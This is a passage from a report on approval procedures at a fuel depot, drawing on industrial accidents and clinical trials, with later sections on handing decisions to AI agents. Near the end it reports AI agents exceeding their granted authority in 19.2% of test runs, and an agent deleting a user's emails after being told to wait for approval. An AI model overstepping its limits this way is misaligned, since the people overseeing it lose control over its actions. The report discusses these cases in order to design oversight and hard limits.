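The shift supervisor's check still matters because two disabled devices can be dangerous where one is tolerable, and the permit records may lag behind what crews are doing. The supervisor is already on shift, so the only change is that they now decide the request, answer for the decision, and may postpone a delivery by up to a day. The operations manager then has no remaining reason to sign, and a message can keep them informed.

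The engineer's approval stays because the arrangement relies entirely on the shut valve. The valve may leak, or a second pipe may enter the tank, and the shift supervisor may not have the training to notice. The approval step still needs to change, because an engineer who relies on the maintenance team's description will tend to repeat any mistakes in it. The depot could give the engineer the current piping drawing and the latest leak test, and ask for the engineer's judgement before sharing anyone else's comments. If the same arrangement comes up repeatedly on the same tank, the engineer could approve it once as a standard method with written conditions, then review only the exceptions.

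The depot would then have two signatures instead of five. If each took an hour on average, the wait would fall from five hours to two, plus whatever time the agent needs. But the depot must fit the interlock before it removes any signatures. Without it, preventing an overflow would again depend on the operator's signature, and the maintenance supervisor's mistakes would matter again.

### Risk classes under cost pressure

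The procedure depends on how people interpret words such as "noticeably" and "serious", and those people usually want the work to go faster. A manager who wants to drop an approval can call the accident unlikely or a backup adequate. Next year, someone can cite that decision to justify dropping another approval where the risk is slightly higher. Each step looks reasonable, but after several of them the depot's list of critical approvals may be empty.

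To limit subjectivity, ICMM defines a material accident by its consequences, which are harder to play down than its probability. This helps in judging whether an accident is material, but judging whether losing a control would "significantly increase" the risk still depends partly on likelihood and so remains subjective. A threshold based on the worst foreseeable loss can also lead a site to treat too many approvals as critical. Almost any mistake near a petrol tank could in theory cause a fire, and a depot that called every signature critical would have no way to set priorities.

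An analyst who wants a particular answer can get it from a formula as well as from a risk class. After Buncefield, the British safety regulator funded *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* to see how fuel sites were carrying out these studies. The Process Safety Leadership Group's list of problems in LOPA studies includes unjustified valve reliability figures, data that the site's own experience didn't support, and risk targets meant for all hazards together but applied to a single accident.

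The depot can make drift easier to see by writing down the reason for each class and the evidence that would change it. It can also have two groups, one from another site, classify the same approvals separately and discuss only their disagreements. It can count the changes each year. If nine approvals moved to a lower class and none moved up, either the site became much safer or the standard slipped, and someone should find out which. The group's rule of making no claim in case of doubt also helps, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to rely on a weaker safeguard.

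### Approvals that protect only together

Suppose the control-room operator and the shift supervisor would each notice 90 of 100 clashes with deliveries, independently of each other. Together they would miss one. Reviewers find that removing the operator's signature would let nine more through, which may seem tolerable. In a separate review, they find the same for the supervisor's signature. If the depot removes both signatures, all 100 get through, which is 99 more than before, although the two reviews predicted a total of 18 more.

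ICMM's definition of a critical control is open to this mistake. It treats a control as critical if losing it would significantly increase the risk "despite the existence of the other controls". When two controls back each other up, losing either one may not increase the risk much, so neither looks critical. In an article published by Wolters Kluwer (2022), someone who introduced the guide in workshops recalls that experienced miners raised a similar concern, asking what would happen to the controls that weren't selected. The writer admits that the answers at the time were inadequate, and now stresses that a company must establish its full set of controls before picking out the critical ones.

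For approvals, this means running the procedure again after each removal, with only the remaining controls in place. Someone should also examine the final set of controls as a whole before any change takes effect. Mining companies do this with a bowtie diagram, which shows the accident in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the controls in between. As a guide, ICMM expects at least one adequate control for each cause. In the depot's new arrangement, the interlock covers deliveries through the main inlet, but the engineer's review is the only control for a leaking valve, which is another reason to fix that sign-off.

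The objection still has some force, because a diagram shows only the protections people know about. For example, the need for the operations manager's signature may have delayed most jobs until the next morning's meeting, where somebody often mentioned a problem. Nobody would have listed that delay as a control. Removing one approval at a time makes such effects easier to trace, but there may be no warning of a rare accident between removals.

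### Reviewing the removal itself

Removing a signature changes who decides, what they know and how much work they have, even if no equipment changes. The depot's shift supervisor would take over decisions about deliveries from a manager, perhaps during the busiest hour of the shift. This organisational change needs the same formal review as a new valve. AIChE lists management of change among the core attributes of LOPA safeguards, along with independence and reliability. If people can alter a safeguard without review, it may no longer be the one that an analyst assessed.

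Whoever reviews a proposal to remove an approval should not benefit from the time saved. An operations manager with a delivery target, a maintenance supervisor whose technicians are waiting, and a supplier selling the agent all benefit. Even if they are honest, that interest can lead them to judge an uncertain risk acceptable. Approvers also have an interest, so an engineer who objects to the removal should have to give reasons.

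Under ICMM's method, each material accident has an owner, who is a senior line manager responsible for the operation. This makes sense because that manager manages the staff and money that keep the controls working. But the same manager usually answers for production too, and could approve the removal of a check that slows it. The line manager can still own the risk as long as someone else can refuse the change.

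The World Economic Forum comes close to this arrangement for AI agents. It treats any expansion of an agent's authority as a controlled change that needs new evidence and approval from both an accountable risk owner and the person responsible for the deployment. It also wants the organisation to decide in advance how to settle conflicts between value, speed and risk. It doesn't require the risk owner to have no stake in the speed, so an organisation should add that condition. For the depot, the risk owner could be a process safety manager from another site, with access to the records and the authority to stop the change.

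That reviewer would want to see who or what now performs each function of the old signatures, including at night and when the engineer is on leave. They should walk through one request with the people who will handle it. They might find, for instance, that the depot keeps a spare key to the trip in the control-room drawer, so the interlock protects nothing until someone removes the key.

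## Giving the decision to staff on shift

Letting on-shift staff decide saves the time they would spend reaching someone elsewhere. That delay can be fatal in an emergency, and official inquiries have described people who waited for an order while an accident got worse. The inquiries also found other causes of delay, such as failed telephones, blocked valves and managers who didn't use the authority they had.

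### The platforms that kept pumping

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by the US company Occidental. The explosion and fires killed 167 people. Piper Alpha shared its oil pipeline to shore with two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha*, the valve meant to isolate Piper Alpha from this pipeline appears not to have closed tightly, so the neighbours' oil ran back onto the burning platform. The burning oil heated the gas pipes, and the one from Tartan burst about 20 minutes after the first explosion.

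SINTEF's *Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a Norwegian study of the conditions behind major accidents, reconstructs the delay on Claymore from Lord Cullen's public inquiry report. Occidental's manual allowed Claymore's manager to shut down production on his own initiative. At about 22:15 his operations superintendent, who had heard about the fire from a ship close to Piper Alpha, said he wanted to shut the oil line. The pressure in the pipelines was steady, so the manager kept producing. The superintendent raised it again at 22:20 and 22:30, but the manager believed that Piper Alpha's fire pumps, which never delivered any water, could control the fire.

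The telephones had failed, and Claymore's manager spent several minutes reaching Occidental's emergency centre by satellite. While he was talking to a senior manager on shore, the superintendent shouted to ask him whether Claymore should shut down. Shutdown began at about 23:00. The senior manager testified that he had ordered it, but Claymore's manager testified that he had decided himself. Cullen concluded that the order had caused the shutdown and that Claymore's manager had not wanted to take the responsibility.

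Removing an approval step would not have helped, because the manager of the connected platform didn't need approval to shut down. Under the manual, the damaged platform was expected to start any shutdown of the whole system, but the first explosion had wrecked Piper Alpha's control room. The manager said he would have shut down if someone on Piper Alpha had asked. Nobody had trained him for the loss of an entire platform. Cullen thought regular exercises would have prevented much of the delay, and recommended that operators have a procedure for shutting down when a connected platform is in trouble.

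It is less clear how much a faster decision would have achieved. Cullen thought stopping the oil before 22:20 would probably have delayed the first gas pipe's rupture, but was less sure about the effect of stopping it later. The superintendent first asked only five minutes before the rupture, and the controlled shutdown that Claymore eventually used took ten minutes, so only an immediate emergency shutdown would have stopped Claymore's oil in time. Macleod and Richardson agree that stopping the oil would probably have made a difference, but think releasing the pressure in the gas lines almost certainly would not have, because it would have taken too long.

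More people may have died on Piper Alpha itself because they waited for orders. The energy secretary told the British Parliament that, according to Cullen, far fewer people might have died in the accommodation block if someone had told them to get out by any means they could (Hansard, 1990). At least 81 men were sheltering there when the block slid into the sea.

### Venting and seawater at Fukushima Daiichi

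On 11 March 2011, a tsunami knocked out most of the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese nuclear plant. The plant's operator, TEPCO, later published an account of two decisions that critics said it had delayed. TEPCO denies hesitating and has an interest in doing so, but the times it gives help distinguish delays caused by approvals from delays with other causes.

The first decision was to vent Unit 1, releasing gas from the containment around the reactor before the pressure broke it. Venting also releases radioactive material. At 0:06 on 12 March the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, told staff to prepare. TEPCO's president and the government had both agreed by about 1:30, but nobody set out to open the valves until 9:04. Meanwhile, staff had to work out from drawings how to vent without power, and TEPCO was checking whether nearby residents had left. Radiation then kept the staff from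 opening one of the valves.

The second decision was to cool the reactor with seawater, because fresh water was limited. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* (2011) states that Yoshida ordered preparations around noon and that the president approved them. At 14:54 Yoshida ordered the injection, but an explosion at 15:36 wrecked the hoses, and seawater didn't flow until 19:04.

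The need for approval then nearly stopped the cooling. At 19:25, TEPCO staff at the prime minister's office reported that he had not yet agreed to the use of seawater. He wanted an assurance that it would not restart the nuclear chain reaction. Headquarters decided to suspend the injection, partly because it would need the government's cooperation later, but Yoshida kept the water flowing. TEPCO later concluded that headquarters had put an outside opinion above the judgement of the person responsible for the emergency work.

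| Period | What held up the work | Would fewer approvals have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Claymore, 22:00 to 22:15 | Unclear news from Piper Alpha | No |
| Claymore, 22:15 to 23:00 | The manager misjudged the fire and, on Cullen's finding, didn't want to decide alone | No, he already had the authority |
| Venting, 0:06 to 1:30 | Approvals, while staff prepared | Very little |
| Venting, 1:30 to 9:04 | No procedure for venting without power; checks on the evacuation | Only if the evacuation check was what delayed the start |
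| Venting, after 9:04 | Radiation near the valve | No |
| Seawater, 14:54 to 19:04 | Unfinished hose lines, then the explosion | No |
| Seawater, from 19:25 | The prime minister had not agreed | Yes, if Yoshida had obeyed headquarters |

On-shift staff at Fukushima also made a decision that turned out badly. According to *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from the official investigation, shift supervisors were responsible for decisions in an accident. They had to ask the site's emergency centre only in exceptional cases, such as when an action would greatly affect the plant. At Unit 3, the shift and some of the centre's staff decided to stop a failing cooling system and switch to a pump that worked at lower pressure. The switch required a relief valve to open, but the valve stayed closed.

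TEPCO defends the decision on the grounds that an indicator light suggested the valve had power, and that the cooling system might have broken down and leaked steam. But the shift had no way to call the people setting up the new water line and assumed that it was ready. The whole site took about an hour to learn that the switchover had failed. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* lists water injection at Unit 3 among the problems that a comparison with the nearby Fukushima Daini plant made clear.

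### High-reliability research

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, including US aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts report that, despite the ships' strict hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking person on deck could suspend flight operations without asking permission. Superiors might criticise the decision afterwards but would not punish the person for being wrong.

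La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, found that authority in such organisations shifted with the pace of work. In quiet periods, orders came down through the ranks. When work became intense, decisions passed to the people with the most relevant knowledge, whatever their rank. In an emergency, everyone took a role they had rehearsed. Weick and Sutcliffe called the second pattern "deference to expertise" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). On Claymore, it would have been a reason to give the decision to the superintendent, who was in touch with the ship beside the fire.

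Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems need to be managed in two contradictory ways. When parts interact in unexpected ways, the people nearby need freedom to work out what is happening. When a failure spreads quickly from one part to the next, he thought, the system needs strict central control. Three platforms that share pipelines have both problems. The carriers handled this by switching between the two ways of working, which takes constant practice.

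The research is weak evidence that moving a decision to staff on shift makes work safer. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and observed them, without comparing them with similar ones that kept decisions with senior staff. The carriers also had intensive training and many people watching the same deck, and these may explain much of their safety.

### Permission given in advance

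Most plants can't rehearse as much as a carrier crew, but they can set delegation limits for on-shift staff in advance.

The US rule for reactor emergencies, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows the company running a plant to depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety. The action must be reasonable, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would protect people adequately. Under paragraph (y), at least a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand, and an operating plant always has one on shift. The company must then tell the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour.

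The rule therefore keeps an approval step but moves it to someone who is already at the plant and has passed the NRC's examination. It would have allowed a decision like Yoshida's over seawater only if a licensed senior operator had approved it, since a site superintendent doesn't necessarily hold that licence.

Hospitals use standing orders for more ordinary decisions. For example, a standing order can let a nurse start or stop a treatment when a patient meets set criteria. Under 42 CFR 482.24(c)(3), which applies to US hospitals in the Medicare programme, the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy must approve each order. The order must follow nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines, and the hospital must regularly review whether it is still useful and safe. A doctor or other responsible practitioner must still sign the patient's record promptly, but the patient doesn't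 have to wait for the signature.

### Trials of nurse-led protocols

Researchers have tested this kind of delegation in randomised trials. Many of the trials concern weaning, which means gradually taking a recovering patient off a ventilator. Traditionally, a doctor decides each step. Under a protocol, nurses or respiratory therapists check the patient against written criteria and move to the next step when the patient meets them.

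Blackwood, Burns and colleagues (2014) combined 17 trials with 2,434 adult patients in the Cochrane review *Protocolized versus non-protocolized weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation in critically ill adult patients*. Weaning protocols shortened the average time on a ventilator by 26% (95% confidence interval 13% to 37%) and stays in intensive care by 11%. The review found no clear difference in deaths, but the odds of dying in hospital could have been anywhere from about a fifth lower to a quarter higher.

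Results varied widely between the trials behind this average. *A randomized, controlled trial of protocol-directed versus physician-directed weaning from mechanical ventilation* (Kollef, Shapiro and colleagues, 1997) assigned 357 patients to be weaned either by nurses and therapists following a protocol or under doctors' direction. The median time on the ventilator was 35 hours with the protocol and 44 hours with doctors directing. But *A prospective, controlled trial of a protocol-based strategy to discontinue mechanical ventilation* (Krishnan, Moore and colleagues, 2004) found no significant benefit from a protocol among 299 patients. The intensive care unit in that trial had plenty of doctors, who already assessed patients in a structured way every day.

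This contrast suggests that a protocol helps most where patients would otherwise wait for a doctor, as the queue formula predicts. It may also help by requiring staff to check every patient every day, which a hospital could require without delegating the decision. The trials can't fully separate these effects. Staff also knew which method they were using. Some protocols ran on a computer, and in some trials a doctor still decided when to remove the breathing tube.

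Urinary catheters are a simpler case. They can cause infections, so staff should remove them when the patient no longer needs them, but a nurse may have to wait for an order. In *Stop orders to reduce inappropriate urinary catheterization in hospitalized patients* (2008), Loeb, Hunt and colleagues randomly assigned 692 patients in three Canadian hospitals to usual care or to a prewritten order for nurses to remove the catheter if the patient no longer met the criteria for having one. Patients with the order had a catheter for 1.34 fewer days on average.

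Infection rates were similar, at 19.0% of patients with the order and 20.2% with usual care. Nurses had to reinsert the catheter in 8.6% of patients with the order and 7.0% of those with usual care. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the risk.

*Reducing unnecessary urinary catheter use and other strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infection* (Meddings, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger effect on infections. Across 11 studies, infections per day of catheter use fell by 53% after hospitals introduced reminders or stop orders. Most of these studies compared a hospital before and after the change, so other improvements may explain part of the fall.

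A nurse at the bedside can see most of what these decisions require, and a doctor is usually nearby if something goes wrong. Applying the results to a decision whose errors are hard to see or correct would be a mistake. Even in these trials, the evidence for shorter treatment is stronger than the evidence for fewer deaths or infections.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Transocean owned the rig, and BP was in charge of the well. *Deep Water* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) is the report of the US presidential commission that investigated the disaster.

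BP reviewed the original well design carefully and had a management-of-change process for later changes to it. But changes to drilling procedures in the last weeks and days usually didn't go through that process. The commission found that BP's Macondo team made these changes ad hoc, without formal risk analysis or review by the company's other experts. The team repeatedly rewrote the plan for temporarily sealing the well before the rig left. BP's managers on the rig first saw the final version on the morning of the explosion.

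That plan had the crew replace heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater before setting another cement plug. The mud's weight helped hold back the oil and gas, so removing it made the well depend more on the cement already at the bottom. To test that cement, the crew lowered the pressure in the well and watched for a leak. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the cement had failed. But no fluid flowed from a second pipe, and the people on the rig accepted that as a pass.

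The staff on the rig had no standard procedure for the test and no formal training in reading it. The commission also found that BP either had no policy requiring staff to call shore for a second opinion about confusing data or didn't enforce one. The well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. Several of the risky decisions saved time, though the commission didn't establish that anyone knowingly traded safety for money.

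The failure on Deepwater Horizon differed from the one on Claymore, where the manager could decide but sought an order from shore. BP's engineers and rig managers quickly made decisions that needed more scrutiny. Many of the late changes came from engineers on shore, so Deepwater Horizon is only partly a case of on-shift authority. It is better evidence against letting any small team revise its own plan without review.

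### Conditions for handing over a decision

These cases point to five conditions that a plant can check before giving a decision to the shift.

| Condition | A case where it was missing | What the fuel depot could require |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Nobody on the rig had formal training in reading the pressure test | The shift supervisor practises on requests that should be refused as well as sound ones |
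| Information | The Unit 3 shift couldn't confirm that the new water line was ready | A current list of jobs and disabled devices, and a way to ring the technician |
| Written limits | Claymore's manual let the manager act, but expected the damaged platform to start the shutdown | A plain rule stating which requests the supervisor may approve and when to call the engineer |
| Freedom from production pressure | The Macondo well was late and over budget | The supervisor may postpone a delivery without having to justify the cost |
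| Review afterwards | Occidental failed to fix its permit system after a fatal accident in 1987 | Someone from outside the shift examines a sample of decisions each month, including refusals |

Good training and generous limits won't help if the supervisor has no way to learn that a second alarm is disabled. Some conditions also take more effort to meet than others. A depot can write limits in a week, but it may need months to find out whether a supervisor can recognise a bad request.

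Production pressure is the hardest to remove because it doesn't have to come from a direct order. A worker from Piper Alpha told a National Academies workshop that the platform usually shut down for three to six weeks in summer while crews tested its safety valves. He said that in 1988, demand for oil and the platform's cash flow were too high for Occidental to consider stopping. Staff on shift would have had difficulty correcting that decision through individual permits.

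The limits also need to cover changes to the plan. If the depot's supervisor has approved a four-hour repair with the inlet valve locked, the technician shouldn't be able to turn it into a two-day repair with the valve open by sending a message. The supervisor's authority should end when the facts it depends on change, and the new plan should go to whoever would have reviewed it at the start.

### Authority to stop and authority to go on

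Stop-work authority is the right of any worker to halt a job they believe is dangerous, without asking permission. The US offshore regulator made it compulsory in 2013, in 30 CFR 250.1930. Under the rule, anyone may stop work that creates an imminent danger, and the company must not punish them for it. Only the person with "ultimate work authority", whom the company names in advance, may allow work to resume.

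The rule treats authority to stop a job differently from authority to carry on because mistakes in each have different costs. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs £20,000, while carrying on in real danger leads to a £10 million accident. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above 0.2%, so a worker can be wrong nearly every time and still save money on average.

The number of people with authority matters too. Suppose five people watch a dangerous job, and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger, independently of the others. If any of them can stop the job, it continues only when all five miss the danger, which happens about 0.03% of the time. If any of them can authorise it to go on, it continues when at least one misses the danger, which happens about 67% of the time. In practice people miss the same things, so the gap is smaller, but giving more people the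 right to stop the job still makes it less likely to continue when it is dangerous.

These arguments hold only if stopping leaves the plant in a safer state. At Fukushima, headquarters wanted to stop the seawater injection, and the shift at Unit 3 stopped one cooling system before another was working. Both the seawater and the cooling system were protecting the reactor. A depot should therefore define "stop" for each job. For the tank, it might mean keeping the inlet valve shut and putting the trip back into service, so leaving with the trip disconnected would not count as stopping.

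People with the authority to stop a job don't always use it. Claymore's manager testified that his subordinates could also have shut down production, yet the superintendent kept asking him to do it. Transocean's workers had the right to stop a job too, but that gave little protection once the people on the rig had accepted the pressure test as a pass. Plants need to have staff practise stopping jobs and, as on the carriers, avoid punishing people who stop a job that turns out to be safe.

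### How an AI agent can help the shift decide

The person on shift can keep the decision while an AI agent does much of the searching. On Piper Alpha, a crew had removed a relief valve from a pump under one permit, while other maintenance on the same pump had a separate permit. The night shift knew about the maintenance but not about the missing valve, and restarted the pump, which probably caused the first explosion. Macleod and Richardson explain that the platform kept suspended permits in the safety office and filed them by trade, so even someone searching there could easily have missed the connection between the two permits.

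If the crew had recorded the removal correctly, an agent could have matched permits by pump, pipe and location, and warned the shift that two of them affected the same equipment. SINTEF reports that Cullen also recommended physically locking isolated valves, which works even when the record is wrong. A plant should have both locks and permit matching, because a lock on one pump doesn't reveal a conflict elsewhere.

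The agent could prepare a file for the depot's supervisor before the request arrives, with the current drawing, the delivery schedule, the latest leak test and a list of every other device out of service. It could then check each written condition and mark it as met, not met or unknown. At Macondo, similar software could have compared each new version of the plan with the previous one and listed the changes that nobody had reviewed. Someone would still have had to refuse to proceed until the changes had been reviewed.

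An agent should show how old each reading is and mark missing data as "unknown", instead of reducing everything to a green light. On Claymore, the manager was reassured by steady pressure readings, although they didn't show whether the fire was under control. The system that should have sent data from the other platforms had failed, and staff were reading gauges by hand. The supervisor should also see the facts before any recommendation to approve, because the recommendation could cause automation bias.

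Each morning, an AI agent could list the hospital patients who seem to meet the criteria for removing a catheter, and a nurse would examine each one before acting. If the nurse still needed a doctor's order, the list would only be a reminder, and the patient might keep waiting. The list would save nurses from searching for these patients, but to remove the wait, the hospital would also need a standing order that lets nurses take out catheters without asking a doctor each time.

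Staff on shift must be able to work without the agent, because an emergency may cut off the agent's data or power. The depot could keep a printed list of disabled devices in the control room and hold some exercises with the agent switched off.

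## Giving the decision to an AI agent

An agent that gathers documents for the depot's shift supervisor makes no decisions. The depot could go further and let an agent propose an answer, reject requests or approve them, but each of these arrangements fails in a different way.

### Five arrangements, from least authority to most

| What the agent does | Who decides | What the person sees | How it fails |
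|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the file | The person | Documents that the agent selected | The agent leaves out the one that mattered |
| Recommends | The person, at least formally | The file and a proposed answer | The person accepts a wrong answer |
| May refuse but not approve | The agent can refuse; the person decides the rest | Only the requests that the agent let past | The person checks less carefully, or the agent holds up sound requests |
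| Approves within limits and refers the rest | The agent inside the limits, the person outside them | Referred requests, and a log of the others | The agent treats a request as inside the limits when it isn't |
| Approves everything, with later review | The agent | A log, once work has started or finished | Harm comes before the review |

Preparing the file can still be a large job. *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* (Neely, 2026) describes a wealth manager, Arca, whose agents help with client work lasting up to ten days, such as planning how to fund a tax bill. The agents can't move money, sell assets or write to the client. A person reviews the plan, adjusts it and carries it out. These are the company's own claims. Neely points out that the adviser chooses among options the agent has already picked and ranked.

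An agent that can refuse requests but not approve them can still make a procedure less safe. A person still approves everything that goes ahead, but may catch a smaller share of faults once the agent is there. Suppose the shift supervisor alone stops 80 of 100 faulty requests, so 20 go ahead. An agent placed in front of the supervisor stops 60 and passes on 40. If the supervisor still stops 80% of those, only 8 go ahead. If the supervisor relies on the agent and stops only 40%, 24 go ahead, which is worse than having no agent. At 50%, 20 go ahead, the same as without the agent. The supervisor's rate could fall partway to 50% without any inattention, because the faults that get past the agent are probably harder to catch.

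Reviewing decisions afterwards lets one person cover many of them, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it reveals individual harm late. It is better at finding patterns. If a reviewer reads a random tenth of the agent's approvals, a mistake that affects one request has a 10% chance of appearing in the sample, while one that affects 20 requests has an 88% chance of appearing at least once. Later review may be good enough for booking technicians, but not for decisions about a tank that can overflow in 20 minutes.

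*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by which of five roles they leave to the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs sign-off for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs but has no control other than an emergency off-switch.

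If the agent only prepares the file, the supervisor is an operator. If it also recommends an answer, the supervisor is a collaborator, and if it leads the review and asks for comments, the supervisor is a consultant. The supervisor is an approver when the agent works within limits, and an observer when the supervisor only reviews its decisions later. None of these roles exactly fits an agent that may refuse but not approve, because they are defined by how much a person takes part, not by whether the agent's mistakes cause delays or accidents.

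Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which at the depot would be the technician. The depot should give that role to someone else, because a technician who wants to start work shouldn't decide the cases the agent can't resolve. More usefully for a plant, they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a depot that buys a better model can still require approval before every step.

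### Delegation limits as four conditions

An agent can approve within limits only if someone has written limits that are precise enough to test. *Toward a Science of Intent* does this with four conditions on an action *a*:

*a* is within the limits if meaning(*a*), evidence(*a*), procedure(*a*) and institution(*a*) all hold

The agent must understand the request, use permitted and current sources, follow an allowed method, and have the authority to act. If it misses any of these requirements, it has failed even if its answer is right. For example, it could estimate a repair time correctly from a superseded manual, or correctly approve a job that only the engineer may approve.

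Under the depot's new arrangement, an agent takes over the maintenance supervisor's check on the request to disable the high-level trip. It decides only whether the job requires disabling the trip and whether four hours is realistic. The shift supervisor and the process safety engineer still decide the rest. Suppose the depot lets the agent approve repairs of up to six hours on tanks fitted with the key interlock.

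| Condition | What must hold for the switch replacement | If it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The request names one tank, one trip, one job and the hours, and the alarm log shows false alarms from that switch | Ask the technician |
| Evidence | The maintenance records are current, and today's stock list includes a new switch | Find a current record, or refer the request |
| Procedure | The agent compared the planned time with past repairs and logged its sources | Carry out the missing check |
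| Institution | The repair takes six hours or less, and the tank has the interlock | Refer the request to the shift supervisor |

The four-hour request meets all four conditions, so the agent approves its part. A six-hour request is at the boundary if similar repairs have sometimes taken longer, so the agent asks the shift supervisor. A two-day repair is outside the limits, so the agent must refer it or do nothing, even if the repair looks sensible.

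Often the agent can only estimate whether the conditions hold. The paper then allows the action if

probability that all four conditions hold ≥ α(severity)

where α is a threshold that never falls as the action becomes more serious. The four conditions together are harder to satisfy than any one of them. If each holds with 99% probability, the chance that all four do is somewhere between 96% and 99%, depending on whether they tend to fail together.

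The paper leaves the choice of α open. One way to set it is to compare the expected harm of deciding wrongly with the cost of asking. If the person who receives the referral would get the answer right, the agent should decide alone only when

(1 − probability) × harm if a condition fails < cost of referring

which gives α = 1 − cost of referring / harm. Suppose a referral costs £200 in waiting, as in the break-even test. If a wrong repair estimate costs £2,000 for a late delivery, α is 90%, and an agent that is at least 96% sure may decide. If a wrong judgement about whether the shut valve really isolates the tank does £500,000 of harm, α is 99.96%, and the same agent must refer the request. This agrees with the earlier decision to keep the engineer.

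The probability must come from the agent's results on past requests, not from its stated confidence. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that current AI systems write in much the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds, and that their stated confidence is only weakly related to their reliability.

Limits on single actions can also fail to control their combined effect. An agent allowed to extend a repair by one hour could do so eight times without exceeding its limits. *Toward a Science of Intent* therefore adds conditions on whole sequences of actions, such as their order and cumulative risk. The depot could cap the total time a trip is out of service.

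The same formal treatment helps with later changes. Making any of the four conditions stricter can only shrink the set of allowed actions, so the depot can tighten the limits without accidentally permitting something new. Giving the agent a new tool or role, however, adds actions that nobody considered when writing the limits.

### Software that holds the agent to its limits

Telling an agent its limits doesn't guarantee that it will stay within them. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on research at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of cases across thousands of test runs. It also reports that in February 2026 an agent deleted emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta who had told it to wait for approval.

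The 19.2% can't be used to predict the depot's rate, because requests there are far more uniform than the tasks people give to general assistants, but even 1% would be too high for a limit meant to prevent a fire. The depot's agent should send its approval to the permit software, which should check the limits again before issuing a permit. The software can confirm that the repair lasts six hours or less, that the tank has the interlock and that the total time allowed hasn't run out. The agent should have no login that lets it issue a permit directly, edit the limits or alter the log. If it approves a two-day repair, the software will then refuse the permit and the log will show the attempt.

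Fixed software can compare six hours with a cap, but it can't determine whether four hours is realistic for a corroded switch. The agent has to judge that, so the depot should set the cap at a level where a wrong judgement would be tolerable.

The agent shouldn't write the limits either. Dykstra argues that accountable people must decide in advance which actions need review and which nobody may delegate, then revisit those decisions as conditions change. One practical reason is that anything the agent misunderstands would affect both its decisions and the limits on them. If it assumed that a shut valve never leaks, it would approve a repair behind a leaking valve and also write limits that allowed the repair. The agent could still draft a change to the limits, for example after finding that the shift supervisor approves every seven-hour repair it refers, but the risk owner would decide whether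 to adopt it.

Dykstra also recommends narrowing an agent's authority when it has less evidence. For the depot, this could mean the agent refers every request while the maintenance database is down.

### Automation bias in recent experiments

When a person keeps the decision, the arrangement works only if that person notices when the agent is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag.

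Researchers can measure errors of commission by asking for a person's own answer, showing them the system's advice, and counting how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes this measure and explains that it separates automation bias from other causes of error.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy. Participants made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, so plant managers who guard only against excessive trust may miss cases where approvers ignore good advice.

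The 9.0% probably understates the problem for ordinary approvals, because participants had already given their own answer, while an approver at a plant usually sees the recommendation before forming a view. The experiment also didn't cover errors of omission, which may be more common at a depot where the engineer reads a list of risks written by the agent.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens make refusing take more effort, because approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation. The depot could ask for a one-sentence reason for either decision.

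Adding an explanation to the recommendation may not help. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research that found explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An approver can quickly check that the last five repairs of this switch took under three hours. A paragraph on why the inlet valve should hold is much harder to check, and may only make the recommendation more persuasive. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but then the approver has to do the whole review and the agent saves less time.

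### What an approver can learn from a summary

Suppose the agent's summary states that the inlet valve is shut, and the valve leaks. The engineer's screen looks exactly as it would for a sound request. An engineer who has only the screen can't treat the two requests differently, so for faults that the summary doesn't show:

approver's catch rate = share of sound requests with the same summary that the approver refuses

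In the break-even test, the engineer wrongly refused 2% of all requests. If they refused sound requests with this summary at the same rate, they would stop about 2% of the requests with a hidden leak, but the review needed to catch 30% to justify a two-hour wait. Reading the summary more carefully wouldn't help, and refusing more requests would delay sound repairs as often as it stopped faulty ones.

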